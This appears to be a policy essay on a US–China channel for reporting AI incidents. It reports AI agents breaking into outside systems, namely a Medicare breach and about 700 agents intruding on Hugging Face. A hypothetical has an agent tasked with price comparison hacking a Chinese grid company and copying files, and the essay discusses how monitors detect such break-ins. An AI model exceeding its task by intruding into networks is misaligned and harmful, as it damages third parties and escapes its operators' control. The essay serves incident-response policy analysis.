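Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he complained to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and described the case in a speech to the United Nations, and that the incident may have affected three other government systems. The released messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A rival government would have even more reason to worry,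 since the news could embarrass it or expose a weakness to other attackers.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in the same month that Australia heard from OpenAI. Earlier contacts had been limited. The two presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials met about it in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the American think tank Brookings, calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 the presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

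US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. Afterwards he said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He did not explain how it would work. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry counted the AI discussions at that round of trade talks as the first session of a dialogue.

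After the presidents met in Washington later that week, both governments announced the channel. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the phrase "AI-related incidents", which is broader than Bessent's wording. The White House adopted the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

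On 10 November, Bessent again described a direct channel for serious incidents, in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, which would go beyond warnings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

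The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have said that the incident channel is working. Caixin's opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

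Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism for managing AI crises. He said the two countries would need to accept that both are vulnerable, but would not need strategic trust. He thought the channel would need named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considered the channel easy to set up but wondered whether the two sides would use it effectively. Lim and Kok note that the plan gives companies no role. The Medicare case suggests that this is the most serious gap, because the company knew of the incident long before any government did.

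#### Copying, chips and export controls

On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about this. China called the accusation groundless.

The dispute affects what a warning could contain. A full record of an incident would include text produced by the American model, perhaps an unreleased one. One such record would be far too small to train a competing model, but a regular exchange of test results might not be. American companies would therefore have good reason to send a description of what happened and withhold most of the model's text.

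The rivalry over computer chips could also make China distrust some requests. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on relations after Shenzhen, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also describes the dispute as unresolved. China already objects to measures that limit its ability to catch up, so it would probably be even more suspicious of a request to stop developing a dangerous system, but not of a request to disconnect a hacked server.

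China published draft export controls on AI technology in October 2026. Depending on how officials apply them, a Chinese company might have to ask permission before sharing a test or training method with an American one. An explicit exemption for incident notices would prevent uncertainty about whether permission is needed from delaying an urgent warning.

### An American agent in a Chinese network

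Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to compare electricity prices around the world. The agent finds a security flaw in the website of a Chinese provincial grid company, breaks in and copies internal files. This is plausible after the Medicare case, and Lim and Kok describe how about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

#### Detection

The US military uses its own sensors to track satellites, whoever owns the satellites. No comparable system monitors AI agents, so the best evidence is in the logs of the company that runs them. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and that one of them breaks into a computer network each month. Suppose also that the company's monitoring software catches 90% of these break-ins but wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. The software would raise about 3,000 false alarms a month for roughly one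 real break-in.

If a second check clears 99.9% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, about three false alarms a month remain, and the chance of catching the break-in is four in five. People can then read the logs of the few tasks still flagged. The US military screens every satellite for collisions, but each AI company has to check its own agents, and less careful companies may not check at all.

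#### Threshold

An officer deciding whether to send a collision warning has limits for distance, time and probability. The two governments have published no equivalent for AI. Bucknall and colleagues say any such system needs a common definition of an incident and a rule for which types and sizes of incident to report, and to whom.

A probability would be less useful here because the break-in has already happened, so a better rule might depend on what the agent did. The company could notify the grid company whenever an agent got past an access control, and the governments would use their own channel if the agent changed data or reached equipment that controls the power supply. Copied price files might not count as a threat to national security under Bessent's September wording, but they would probably count as an AI-related incident under the Chinese wording. Unless officials settle this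 in advance, China could regard American silence as concealment when the United States thought it had nothing to report.

#### Content

The standard file for close approaches has no counterpart for AI incidents, but it suggests what a notice might include:

| Content of the notice | Closest match in a collision warning | Use to the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the server and time of entry | Identity of the objects and time of closest approach | Finding the break-in in its own logs |
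| Commands the agent sent | Position and velocity | Closing the hole |
| Files it read, changed or left behind | None | Repairing the damage |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Whether the other satellite can manoeuvre | Deciding whether to disconnect the server |
| Gaps in the company's logs | Covariance | Judging what the notice may have missed |
| A person to call | The other operator's contact details | Asking questions |

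The company can include all of this without revealing how it trained the model or how its monitoring works. But the notice describes a way into the grid company's server, so as few people as possible should see it until engineers have fixed the vulnerability.

The grid company can compare the commands with its own records, which makes this warning easier to check than one about debris. But matching records would prove only what the agent did. Chinese officials might still suspect that American spies had sent the agent and were now calling the break-in an accident. The company could show the agent's original instructions to an inspector both governments trust, but none exists yet.

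#### Channel

In this case the company can stop its own agent before warning anyone, whereas with debris only the satellite's operator can act. The warning is still necessary because the security hole remains open and the agent may have left something behind. It also gives Chinese officials an explanation before they find an American intrusion in their power network and draw their own conclusions.

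The company could write to the grid company's security staff, as the US military has written directly to a Chinese address since the 2014 agreement, and tell the American government at the same time. The government's next step is uncertain. The US Treasury has led the talks, and on the Chinese side they fall under a trade mechanism. Neither is an obvious place to report a hacked server at night. While the new channel is still being set up, the national teams that handle ordinary computer attacks in both countries could pass on a notice.

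The AI company may not want to send the warning, because it would be admitting that its own product had broken into a foreign network. An American officer who warns China of debris admits no fault, and the law protects the United States from lawsuits over the data. Suppose that reporting the break-in costs the company $10 million in claims and lost business, while hiding it costs $30 million if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding it costs $6 million on average, which is less than reporting it. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the government would have to add a penalty of more than $20 million for concealment, or bring the cost of reporting below $6 million by limiting the company's liability.

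#### Acknowledgement

The grid company should confirm that it has received the notice, and later that it has fixed the vulnerability. It would matter more to Washington for the Chinese government to reply that it accepts the incident as an accident, but judging by past experience, that would be harder to get. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and the satellite warnings went unanswered for years.

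If the Chinese didn't reply, the Americans would also know less than they do when a satellite operator doesn't reply, because they can at least see whether a satellite moves. The AI company could only find out whether the security hole was closed by testing the Chinese network again, which would look like a second attack.
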